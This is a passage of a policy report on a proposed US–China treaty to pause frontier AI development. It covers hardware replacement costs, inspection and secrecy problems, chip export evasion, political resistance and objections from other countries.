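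The hardwired pause would cost more at the start because it replaces working equipment. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would be worth roughly $630 billion. This is a rough guide, since used chips lose value and simpler replacements might be cheaper. Governments would also have to decide who pays. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property.

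Inspections could expose secrets. Before a large permitted training run, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's staff, and a Chinese inspector could visit an American data centre. The draft treaty lets staff examine the material on site and forbids inspectors from taking data away, but a clever training method may be short enough to remember.

Military sites are even harder to check. If governments exempt them, each will suspect the other of training models there, and if they don't, they must open some of their most secret buildings to a rival. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. That is a useful precedent, but inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, whereas it is harder to check what someone is doing on a computer without also learning how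 they do it.

Trust is low even for ordinary chip exports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how buyers in China can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get round any single point of control, and recommends combining limits on computation with checks on cloud customers and on how people use finished models. This combination would make cheating harder, but most of these controls still depend on governments that want to enforce them.

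At the end of 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to any of this. When Amodei called for slower development in September, President Trump rejected the idea within days because he wanted America to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Xi was meanwhile promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Amodei conceded that a limit both countries could verify might be unattainable. Scher and colleagues also say the political will is missing, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information about large training runs.

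Other countries would have reason to object even if the United States and China agreed. Under the draft treaty, the two governments would set the rules and could veto any change. A country that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips and could face sanctions, or even an attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join under that pressure. But countries such as France and India might see the treaty as a permanent American and Chinese monopoly over the technology, and might hide some chips before they signed.
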